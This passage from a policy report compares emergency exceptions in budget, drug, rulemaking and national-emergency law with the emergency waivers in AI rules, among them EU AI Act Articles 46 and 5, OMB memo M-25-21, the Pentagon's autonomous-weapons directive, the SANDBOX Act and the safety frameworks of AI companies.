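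The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed using the clause for the first time in March 2020, and finance ministers agreed within days. The clause had no fixed end date. A year later the Commission said it would decide when to stop using the clause based mainly on whether economic output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output had reached that level by the end of 2021, but in May 2022 the Commission kept the clause in force through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine, high energy prices and disrupted supplies. These problems were serious, but they were different from the one that had first justified using the clause.

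The EU's escape clause ended on schedule at the end of 2023, and in July 2024 the EU opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. By then it had replaced its old rules with gentler ones. The old rules required a country with debt of 140 per cent of national income to cut a twentieth of the excess over 60 per cent each year, or 4 percentage points. The 2024 rules require such a country to cut at least 1 point a year on average. Many governments had considered the old pace unrealistic even before the pandemic, so the escape clause may only have given them time to negotiate.

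The general clause had no end date until the 2024 rules limited it to one year, with each extension lasting at most another year. A separate national clause lets a single country depart from its spending path when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances. The country must apply, the Commission must recommend approval, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, decides. The Council must set an end date, which can be more than a year away, but each extension is limited to one year.

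In 2025 the Commission invited every country to use the national clause for defence from 2025 to 2028. The exemption covers the rise in a country's defence spending since 2021, up to 1.5 per cent of national income a year. A country whose defence spending rose from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of national income could exclude the whole increase, but if it rose to 3.5 per cent, the country could exclude only 1.5 per cent of national income.

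This cap is a stronger limit than any on the American label, but the outside review was weaker than it looks. The Council opened the clause for 15 countries in July 2025, so more than half of its 27 member governments were applicants. The Commission, which judged the applications, had also designed the scheme. Germany joined in October, after its constitutional change had allowed it to borrow more than the EU rules would otherwise have permitted.

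The clause does not require countries to pay back what they borrow under it. After 2028 they are supposed to fit the higher defence spending within their normal limits by cutting other spending or raising taxes. Much of the money will have gone into larger armies, whose salaries and maintenance costs continue after the clause expires, so governments will have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

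## What happens when safety and procedural rules are waived in emergencies?

Emergency waivers of safety and procedural rules are a closer precedent for suspending AI safety requirements than emergency spending, because they suspend protections instead of budget limits. In an emergency, the US government can relax its rules on testing medicines and on consulting the public about new regulations. The president can also declare a national emergency, which makes special powers under many other laws available.

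### Medicines allowed on early evidence

A drug company normally has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In a crisis, the FDA can lower that standard by issuing an emergency use authorization. The health secretary must first declare that the circumstances justify such authorizations. The FDA must then conclude that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

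On 28 March 2020, early in the covid pandemic, FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which prepares medicines for public health emergencies, requested the authorization, and FDA granted it the same day. Both agencies belong to the health department, so nobody outside it had to agree.

The evidence was thin. A later memorandum (FDA, 2020) listed laboratory studies in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a non-randomized French survey of 20 patients. The French patients who took hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days, and FDA thought it reasonable to expect that this would help people recover.

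FDA allowed doctors to give the drugs, which came from the national stockpile, only to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kg and could not join a clinical trial. It also required hospitals to report what happened to each patient. The authorization had no fixed end date, but FDA could revoke it as soon as the evidence no longer met the legal test.

FDA revoked the emergency authorisation for hydroxychloroquine on 15 June, after 79 days. The most persuasive new evidence came from RECOVERY, an Oxford University trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Of the 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7 per cent died, compared with 23.5 per cent of the 3,132 who received only usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the investigators said the results ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths. In a smaller randomised trial of 150 patients,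 the drug did not clear the virus any faster. FDA's own reviewers also concluded that the recommended doses were probably too low to act against the virus, and that much higher doses would be too toxic.

FDA had received reports of 109 covid patients with serious heart problems after taking the drugs, 25 of whom died. These reports can't show how dangerous the drugs were, because FDA didn't know how many people had taken them, and most of the 109 were also taking other medicines that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Only five of the 385 cases FDA reviewed mentioned use under the authorization. FDA had approved hydroxychloroquine for other diseases, so doctors were already prescribing it widely, and the approved version stayed on the market after FDA revoked the authorization.

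The reporting duty produced little data. By late May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million treatment courses to state and local health authorities, but BARDA had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. FDA couldn't say how many courses had reached hospitals, so the reporting rate may have been higher than those figures suggest. About 32 per cent of the reported patients died, but without a comparison group that figure couldn't show whether the treatment helped. The RECOVERY trial gave a much clearer answer because it was designed to test that. If a government let people use an untested AI system in a crisis, somebody would likewise have to keep testing it, because users' reports might not show whether it worked.

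The emergency also affected checks on how the drugs were made. The Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that Rick Bright, who had been removed as head of BARDA, objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that FDA had not inspected. FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the imported drugs.

### Regulations without public comment

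The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a draft of a regulation and invite public comments before making it final. An agency can skip this step if it finds "good cause", meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency makes this finding itself and must publish it with a short explanation.

The exception waives a procedure without changing safety standards, but that procedure gives outsiders one way to point out that a rule is dangerous or won't work.

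Agencies have often issued major rules (those with a large economic effect, typically $100 million a year or more) without publishing a draft. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that they did this for about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which covers January 2013 to January 2025, identifies 128 such rules out of 1,177, or 11 per cent. The share may not really have fallen, because the second report counts only two kinds of rule.

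Of the 128 rules, 116 were interim final rules, which generally take effect at once and invite comments afterwards. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116, or 71 per cent. GAO did not assess whether they were right to do so.

#### The pandemic peak

Before the pandemic, agencies issued three to ten of the 128 rules a year. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, and from 2023 the number was back to about its earlier level. This is the pattern to expect if agencies use an emergency exception mainly for emergencies.

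However, part of the rise came from a single programme. Congress had told the Small Business Administration to write the rules for its pandemic loans without the usual notice, and 30 of the 55 pandemic rules were for those loans. The need for new loan rules ended with the programme, regardless of how much restraint agencies showed elsewhere.

Half of the 82 good-cause rules were unrelated to the pandemic, and some were unrelated to any emergency. In 2013, for example, the Department of Education skipped public comment on a student loan rule because Congress's changes to the loans would take effect before the comment process could finish. "Good cause" covers more than emergencies, so these rules don't necessarily show that the exemption was stretched beyond its purpose.

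#### What agencies still have to do

Agencies invited comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 interim rules, a clear improvement on 2003 to 2010. The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments* reports that in the earlier period they did so for 77 of the 123 rules in GAO's sample and did not respond in 26 of those cases.

The process is weakest after an interim rule is issued. The rule has no automatic end date, and agencies never issued a final rule for 64 of the 116. Some of those 64 may have lapsed along with the crisis. For the others, the agency could leave the rule in force without answering the comments it had asked for. When agencies did issue a final rule, they nearly always documented that they had considered the comments.

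Courts provide a further check, but only if somebody sues. They have let agencies skip public comment on rules that merely restate a statute, and the Drug Enforcement Administration cited several such decisions in 2020. They can also strike down a rule if the agency's reasons are inadequate. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court struck down on those grounds a rule that let an engine maker pay penalties and keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit.

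Agencies can also use the good cause exception to remove protections. In April 2025 President Trump directed them to skip public comment, where the exception allowed it, when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. GAO says it is too early to know how this will change the use of the exception. A later administration could try to repeal an agency's AI safety regulation this way without showing that there was a crisis.

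### Why national emergencies rarely end

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, including a banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also set up a new procedure, according to Becky Little's article for History.com.

Under the Act, the president alone decides whether there is an emergency, which the law does not define. The president must name the powers that the government will use. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* counts more than 130 provisions in other laws that a declaration makes available, with powers ranging from lifting highway weight limits to shutting down communications facilities. A later count by the center found 150.

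Congress included three safeguards in the Act, and the Brennan Center argues that all of them have failed:

- A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a signature.
- Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such votes were unconstitutional.
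- Congress was supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and for more than 40 years it ignored this duty.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act by February 2026, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump*. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. President Trump renewed it in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

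Since the 1983 ruling, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency. It voted twice to end the emergency that Trump declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall. Twelve Republican senators supported the first attempt, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress could not override him. Congress later passed a law that ended the national emergency over covid on 10 April 2023, a month before the separate public health emergency expired. Congress can end an emergency that the president is ready to give up, but its power to do so matters least in those cases.

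#### Restraint without strong safeguards

Presidents made most of the 91 declarations to impose economic sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and Congress was content to let them, so the total should not be read as a count of suspended protections. The Brennan Center concedes that, outside sanctions, the Act produced "remarkably few abuses" before 2019.

That restraint has weakened under presidents of both parties. In 2022 the Biden administration used the covid emergency to justify cancelling student debt, more than two years into the pandemic and after Congress had declined to pass bills for the same purpose. The Supreme Court blocked the plan.

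Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside sanctions law in the first year of his second term as any other president this century did in four or eight years. The count is rough because it includes every order or proclamation that contains the word "emergency". Diamond is a critic of the administration and works for the legal centre that supplied the data.

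Courts tend to review whether the law allows a president's emergency action, but not whether the declared emergency is real. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the main sanctions law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs, but it did not decide whether the emergency behind them was real. Some powers have even fewer conditions for judges to review. Diamond gives the example of a waiver in the Defense Production Act that removes limits on government investment in industry and requires only that the president has declared a national emergency.

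*The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), from the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation, calls for emergency declarations to lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves them. The Brennan Center wants the same limit. The foundation points out that a president loses little by declaring an emergency, since the declaration takes effect immediately and courts move slowly.

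### An emergency over energy supply

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025. His order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to use emergency procedures for Clean Water Act permits and Endangered Species Act reviews. These procedures shorten environmental checks on energy projects but do not abolish them. Agencies must report regularly on the projects for which they use these procedures.

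Trump argued that the United States produced, refined and transported far too little energy. He said the shortage raised prices, which hurt people on low incomes most, and left the country vulnerable to hostile foreign actors who had already targeted its energy infrastructure. He also called the power grid increasingly unreliable and predicted that this would get much worse as new technology increased demand. The growth of AI data centres makes that prediction plausible. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so a government that waited for blackouts would act too late.

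This is a good argument for building more, but the problem had developed over many years. Trump himself blamed the policies of the previous administration and of some states. The energy shortage would probably not count as "sudden" under the five-part test for emergency spending, though that test doesn't apply to national emergencies.

The order's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar power. This is a stronger objection than the one critics often make, that US oil and gas production was at a record high, which is true but is weak evidence about the grid. Diamond adds that the administration was obstructing wind projects at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of electricity.

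The National Law Review reports that the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in wetlands, announced in April 2025 that it would use its emergency authority. The Corps began speeding up permits for 688 projects, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *States sue over Trump energy emergency order that fast-tracks wetlands destruction*. The Washington State Attorney General says agencies had previously reserved emergency procedures for events like hurricanes and catastrophic oil spills.

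Fifteen states sued over President Trump's energy emergency order in May 2025. The government asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2026, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order* lists no ruling since. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* reports that the judge has remarked on how difficult it is to review one directive "that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions".

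In January 2026 Trump renewed the energy emergency for another year. The Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), repeats the original reasons in one paragraph and gives no figures on energy supply.

#### Seven orders for one coal plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a separate law with a much shorter time limit, lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. In 2015, Congress limited these orders to 90 days, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Inside Climate News reports that earlier secretaries used them only occasionally, mostly for storms and other large disruptions.

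In May 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open just before its planned retirement. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) explains that the department had found a shortage of electricity and generating plants in parts of the Midwest. The order overrode a business decision rather than a safety rule, though critics say it caused air and water pollution that the closure would have prevented. Each time an order expired, the department issued another.

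At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what stopped the law from giving the secretary "carte blanche". The government's lawyer answered that each order needed substantial evidence but called the law "open-ended", according to Utility Dive, a trade news site.

In September a federal appeals court ruled unanimously against the department. Pillard wrote that the power was "a narrow, last-resort backstop" for needs that require immediate action (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The court also warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

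The department maintains that its orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. The Campbell plant supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the severe winter weather of late January 2026. That output doesn't show whether the region would have run short without the plant, or whether the plant had to stay open in milder months.

The ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, and it did not close the plant. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the department issued a seventh order on 13 November. By then the owner had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open.

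### France ends an emergency and keeps the powers

After terrorist attacks in November 2015, the French president, François Hollande, declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law. It gave the police wider powers to restrict people's movements and was due to last 12 days. Parliament had to approve any extension, and it kept doing so for almost two years.

Just before the emergency expired in 2017, parliament wrote several of its measures into ordinary law. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* lists security perimeters, the forced closure of religious establishments and restrictions on movement without a warrant, and argues that the emergency ended "in form rather than substance".

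Parliament at least made this change openly, and may have had good reason to think the threat would last. But once the measures were in ordinary law, nobody had to cite a crisis to keep them. Germany's defence exemption similarly replaced yearly emergency declarations with a permanent exclusion. The same could happen with an AI waiver for the police if legislators legalised the unchecked system just before the waiver expired.

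Courts did not fully make up for this. France's highest administrative court said judges should examine emergency measures with the greatest care, but Johnson cites an analysis of court decisions in which nearly half of the measures received a weaker review.

Johnson also describes Israel, which has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament has to renew the declaration regularly and has always done so, partly because other laws depend on it. Israel has faced real wars in that time, but its government has also used emergency measures for matters unrelated to security. Israel's experience suggests that requiring a vote in Congress may not be enough to end outdated emergencies in the United States.

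### What went with narrower use

A fixed end date does not separate the exceptions that shrank from those that lasted.

| Exception | Who decides | Legal test | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's authorization of malaria drugs | FDA, at another agency's request | Drug may work, and benefits outweigh risks | None fixed | Revoked after 79 days |
| Good cause | The agency writing the rule | Comments impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest | None | Fell back after the pandemic |
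| National emergency | The president | None | One year, renewable | More than half still in effect |
| Power plant orders | The energy secretary | An emergency under the Federal Power Act | 90 days, renewable | Seven orders for one plant |
| French state of emergency | The president, then parliament | Imminent danger to public order, or a disaster | 12 days, extendable | Ended, but some powers stayed |

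Use fell only for the two exceptions without a time limit. Each of the other three had a limit of between 12 days and a year, which the people who wanted to continue could renew or extend.

The scope of a waiver seems to matter more. The FDA's authorization covered two drugs and one group of patients, and an agency that claims good cause must do so for each rule separately. A national emergency can make more than 130 powers available at once, so ending it may disrupt many policies that have come to depend on it.

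It also seems to help if new evidence can show that an exception is no longer justified, and if someone is responsible for checking. FDA had to consider whether the drugs might work, and a trial resolved that question. The president can renew a national emergency without making any finding. The power plant law falls in between because it requires an emergency but lets the secretary decide whether one exists, and a court had to correct the secretary's decision more than a year later.

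These five cases can't prove that design caused the difference. They are a small selection of well-documented examples, and the many other authorizations FDA issued during the pandemic might not fit the pattern. The crises differed too. Demand for new exceptions fell as the pandemic faded, while no single event could settle whether the country has enough energy. FDA also gave up little by withdrawing the malaria drugs, because they turned out not to work, whereas Trump wanted more coal and gas production whether or not there was an emergency.

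Habits and politics may limit the use of emergency powers as much as legal safeguards do. Except when imposing sanctions, presidents used the National Emergencies Act sparingly for decades after the Supreme Court removed the Act's main check, and the law had not been loosened before the border wall emergency of 2019.

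## Which AI rules already allow exceptions in an emergency?

Only a few AI rules contain an exception that depends on an emergency. The EU AI Act has two, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has another. Officials and companies can properly use most of the other exceptions, whether in force or proposed, without an emergency.

### Use before the check is finished

Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a market surveillance authority allow a specific high-risk system to be sold or put into use in its own country before the system's conformity assessment is complete. The authority needs a "duly justified request", and the reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.

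These reasons don't have to be sudden or unforeseen. In its explanatory text, the European Commission justifies the exception by saying that new technologies may be needed quickly, and mentions climate change as well as health and safety. Climate change has built up over decades, so it would fail the "sudden" part of the American five-part test. How widely the exception applies therefore depends largely on the word "exceptional", which the Act does not define.

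The system must still meet the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the authority may grant the waiver only if it concludes that the system does. The waiver therefore lifts only the formal procedure for proving compliance. An emergency authorization from the US drug regulator, by contrast, lowers the standard a product must meet.

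It is hard to see how an authority could quickly conclude that a system complies when the assessment meant to establish this is unfinished. Article 46 doesn't specify what evidence is enough, so a strict authority might do much of the assessment itself and save little time, while a lenient one could accept the developer's assurances.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the developer ordinarily assesses its own system and needs no outside approval, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The emergency route is stricter in one respect, because it requires a public authority's approval. A developer that can assess its own system would want a waiver only if it couldn't complete its checks and paperwork in time.

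The permission lasts for "a limited period" while the assessment continues, and the developer must complete the assessment without undue delay. The article sets no maximum length, so the permission lasts longer if the assessment is slow. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the decision.

For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, only the exceptions in those laws apply, not Article 46 of the AI Act. During an epidemic, a hospital that wanted to use a diagnostic system that had not been checked would therefore need a waiver under the medical device rules.

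### When the police can start first

Police and civil protection authorities may put a high-risk system into service before they have permission. The situation must be urgent, and there must be either exceptional reasons of public security or a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. Environmental harm and damage to industry aren't grounds for this faster route. The authority must request permission while using the system or afterward, without undue delay.

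If the market surveillance authority refuses, the police must stop the use at once and discard all its results and outputs. This gives them a reason not to invoke urgency carelessly, since they could lose whatever they learned. But deleting a match can't undo an arrest already based on it, and the penalty applies only if the police ask for permission.

#### Review by other governments

The national authority must tell the Commission and all other member states about every permission it grants. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified.

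Suppose an earthquake strikes on 1 March, and a civil protection agency immediately starts using an unchecked AI system to rank emergency calls. The agency asks for permission the next day. The market surveillance authority approves on 10 March and notifies the others that day, so they have until 25 March to object.

If another country objects, the Commission must consult the government concerned and give the companies involved a chance to comment. It then decides whether the permission was justified, and if it was not, the national authority must withdraw it. The Commission can also start this process itself if it thinks the permission breaks EU law or the finding of compliance was unfounded. A permission granted without exceptional reasons would break EU law, so the Commission can rule on whether the claimed grounds existed, whereas no official has the job of checking the grounds when Congress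 labels spending an emergency.

This review has several weaknesses. Article 46 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the system's use while the Commission decides, so the emergency calls might be over before it rules. The duty to inform other governments does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement, which they may need to judge a police claim. Those governments may also hesitate to object if they expect to want similar permissions later, much as senators have tended not to challenge each other's emergency labels.

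Under Article 46, the Commission can overturn a national authority's decision to allow an exception, but not a decision to refuse one. It therefore cannot use this procedure to correct an authority that is too cautious in a real crisis.

### Live facial recognition

The second EU exception concerns cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database as they walk past. Article 5 of the Act generally bans the police from using such systems in public places. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out three purposes for which the ban doesn't apply:

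- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses. The police then normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use, but they can start without it in a justified case of urgency. The table compares this rule with the urgent route in Article 46.

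| | Unchecked high-risk system | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requesting approval | No fixed number of hours | 24 hours |
| Who decides | Market surveillance authority | Judge or independent authority |
| What they must find | The system meets the Act's requirements | The use is necessary and proportionate |
| If they refuse | Stop and discard the results and outputs | Stop and delete the data, results and outputs |
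| Who else hears of it | The Commission and all member states | National market surveillance and data protection authorities |

The rule for facial recognition is tighter in most respects. The person who approves its use must be independent of the police and have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary. The approval must limit the time, place and people targeted. The police also can't rely on the system's output alone to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

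In an emergency, the police may postpone getting approval and registering the system in an EU database, but the text doesn't let them postpone the required assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. A police force that wants to be ready for an attack therefore has to complete that assessment beforehand. This is sensible because the police can assess the system in advance, but they can't ask a judge to approve its use against a threat that hasn't appeared yet.

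The 24-hour limit applies only to the request. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision, although national law may, so a short use could begin and end before any ruling.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the wording of these exceptions but delayed the duties they apply to. The main duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

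The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 46 is in the fifth section, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. For stand-alone systems, the exception therefore took effect sixteen months before the duty it lifts. Authorities have no record of using it yet, and there can't be a meaningful one before 2028. Article 5's rule on facial recognition has been in force since February 2025.

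Another provision may exempt more police forces from their duties than Article 46 does. High-risk systems already on the market or in service when the duties start, and later units of the same type and model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that bought an unassessed system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without claiming an emergency.

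The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of many systems where the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and those that police forces supply themselves. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, so it may also be the body that grants emergency permissions for them. If so, the Commission would be reviewing a decision by its own office. The amending law doesn't specify how Article 46 should work in that case.

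AI in machinery, such as the safety components of industrial robots, was already outside Article 46 because machinery has its own EU safety law. The 2026 law moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the AI Act, and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Any emergency exception for an industrial robot would still have to come from the machinery rules.

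### The defence exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, the exclusion applies whoever carries out the activity, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It also applies whether or not anyone has modified the system for the purpose. A government can therefore use a commercial product that would count as high-risk in civilian use without following the Act, as long as it uses the product only for national security.

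The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion to military and national security uses, so if an intelligence service lends its system to the police for ordinary crime, that use should fall under the Act. The Act allows a temporary waiver for public security and does not apply at all to national security, but it defines neither term. This makes it hard to tell which treatment applies in a terrorist attack, which threatens both.

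A government that described its response to an attack as public security would have to justify the request, convince an authority that the system complied and accept review by other countries, but the AI Act would require none of this if the government called the same response national security. Other laws, including human rights law, would still apply. Congress could similarly avoid the emergency label once it created a separate category for war spending. A stricter Article 46 might lead governments to use the national security exclusion more often.

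### Waivers for US government agencies

The US government's rules for its own use of AI, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, have a broader waiver. A White House list of OMB memoranda that runs to late June 2026 shows no replacement.

The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights or safety. Examples include systems that help identify criminal suspects, diagnose patients or decide who gets a public benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. They must also let people give feedback and, where appropriate, appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

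An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a specific system on either of two grounds:

- following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights
- following it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

The first ground suits a real emergency, in which people might die if testing caused a delay. The second doesn't require any danger to the public, so a backlog of benefit claims could qualify if the agency thought clearing it was critical and testing would take too long.

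The officer must give written reasons based on a risk assessment of the specific system and its setting, and must consult other relevant officials, but needs no one else's approval. The same officer must also promote the use of AI across the agency, which makes it awkward for them to judge whether a safety practice is an obstacle. OMB has a similar dual role in emergency spending.

A waiver has no end date, but the officer must certify every year that it is still valid and can revoke it at any time. This is close to the yearly renewal of national emergencies, though the officer must also reassess the waiver if the system or its setting changes significantly.

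#### Public reporting

The disclosure rules are stronger than those in Article 46. The officer must report each waiver and the evidence for it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary and justification. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process dates from the Biden administration and that the 2025 memorandum added the explicit duty to publish.

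OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers even when they withhold AI systems from their public lists. They must publish how many of the withheld systems have a waiver and how many requirements they have waived for each, so outsiders can at least see whether the numbers are growing. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish a list of its AI systems, but the guidance doesn't exempt it from reporting waivers. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both duties and from the safety practices themselves.

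#### Few waivers so far

Agencies seem to have rarely used the waiver. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, found that most didn't mention waivers in their lists of AI systems, and a few mentioned the option but didn't use it. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using a waiver. Its waiver covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, which doesn't seem to be a response to an emergency.

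This could be a sign of restraint, but agencies also have easier ways to avoid the safety practices. The practices don't apply if an official determines in writing that a system isn't high-impact, even if it belongs to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact. By the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026, some agencies had complied, others had reclassified systems and a few seemed to have missed the deadline, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Some of the reclassifications were probably correct, since agencies may have been overcautious at first. Agencies must also publish a summary of these determinations, so outsiders can compare them with the waivers.

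Pilot programmes are also exempt from the practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum doesn't specify how large or how long a pilot can be. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. An agency facing a sudden crisis might find it simpler to call its new system a pilot than to defend a waiver.

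#### Two agencies, two approaches

Agencies can set their own waiver terms within OMB's rules. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase close to the European wording.

*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on particular uses. OMB's waiver, by contrast, covers only the minimum safety practices. The department can waive only its own bans, so a use that a statute or the constitution forbids would still be illegal. But a ban that one official can lift protects people much less, especially if that official works for the agency that wants the forbidden use.

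### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's waiver is much closer to a true emergency exception. The department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. These are mainly weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Some defensive systems under human supervision don't need the review.

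The deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-ranking official, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the separate legal review, in which lawyers check that the weapon complies with the law of war, so the directive requires that review even in an emergency. Article 5 of the EU Act similarly requires its assessment of fundamental rights in an emergency.

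Urgent military need is a narrower ground for a waiver than an impediment to agency operations, and the deputy secretary, who decides, ranks well above the officials who run a weapons programme. But the deputy secretary is part of the department that wants the weapon, and no outside body has to agree that the need is urgent. Urgent military need is also common in wartime, when the department is most likely to ask for new weapons. The directive is the department's own policy, so a later secretary could loosen the conditions for a waiver without a vote in Congress.

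### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which is now before the US Congress. As introduced, the bill would let a company ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or change federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the expected benefits and risks and how it would limit harm. The agency that enforces the regulation would review the request, but the company could appeal a refusal to the head of the White House office.

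A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. Neither the waiver nor its renewals would require an emergency. The company would have to report certain harmful incidents within 72 hours and would remain liable for harm to consumers. The White House office would also recommend to Congress which of the waived rules to repeal or amend.

Supporters of such schemes argue that many rules were written before modern AI existed and that a supervised trial is the best way to learn which ones still make sense. This is a reasonable case for experiments, though ten years is a long time for a trial. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

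The bill would matter for emergencies mainly because a company that can get a ten-year waiver by promising benefits has little reason to seek a short one by proving a crisis. The bill's route from waiver to repeal also resembles events in France, where parliament made temporary police powers permanent.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the most powerful AI models, don't appear to contain an emergency exception. They mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and neither requirement would usually delay a response to a crisis. California shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

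Governors could probably suspend these AI laws in an emergency, even though the laws contain no exception for one. In a declared state of emergency, California's governor can suspend any regulatory statute if strict compliance would hinder the response. New York's governor has a similar power over state laws, for 30 days at a time, with extensions. Neither power was designed for AI laws, and the legislatures wrote no AI-specific conditions for a governor to follow.

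### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some AI companies' own safety frameworks include exceptions triggered by competition rather than a public emergency. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

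Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar clause in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company reasoned that if a competitor was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and to push the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to hold back on its own when its safeguards fell short, partly because rivals might go ahead anyway.

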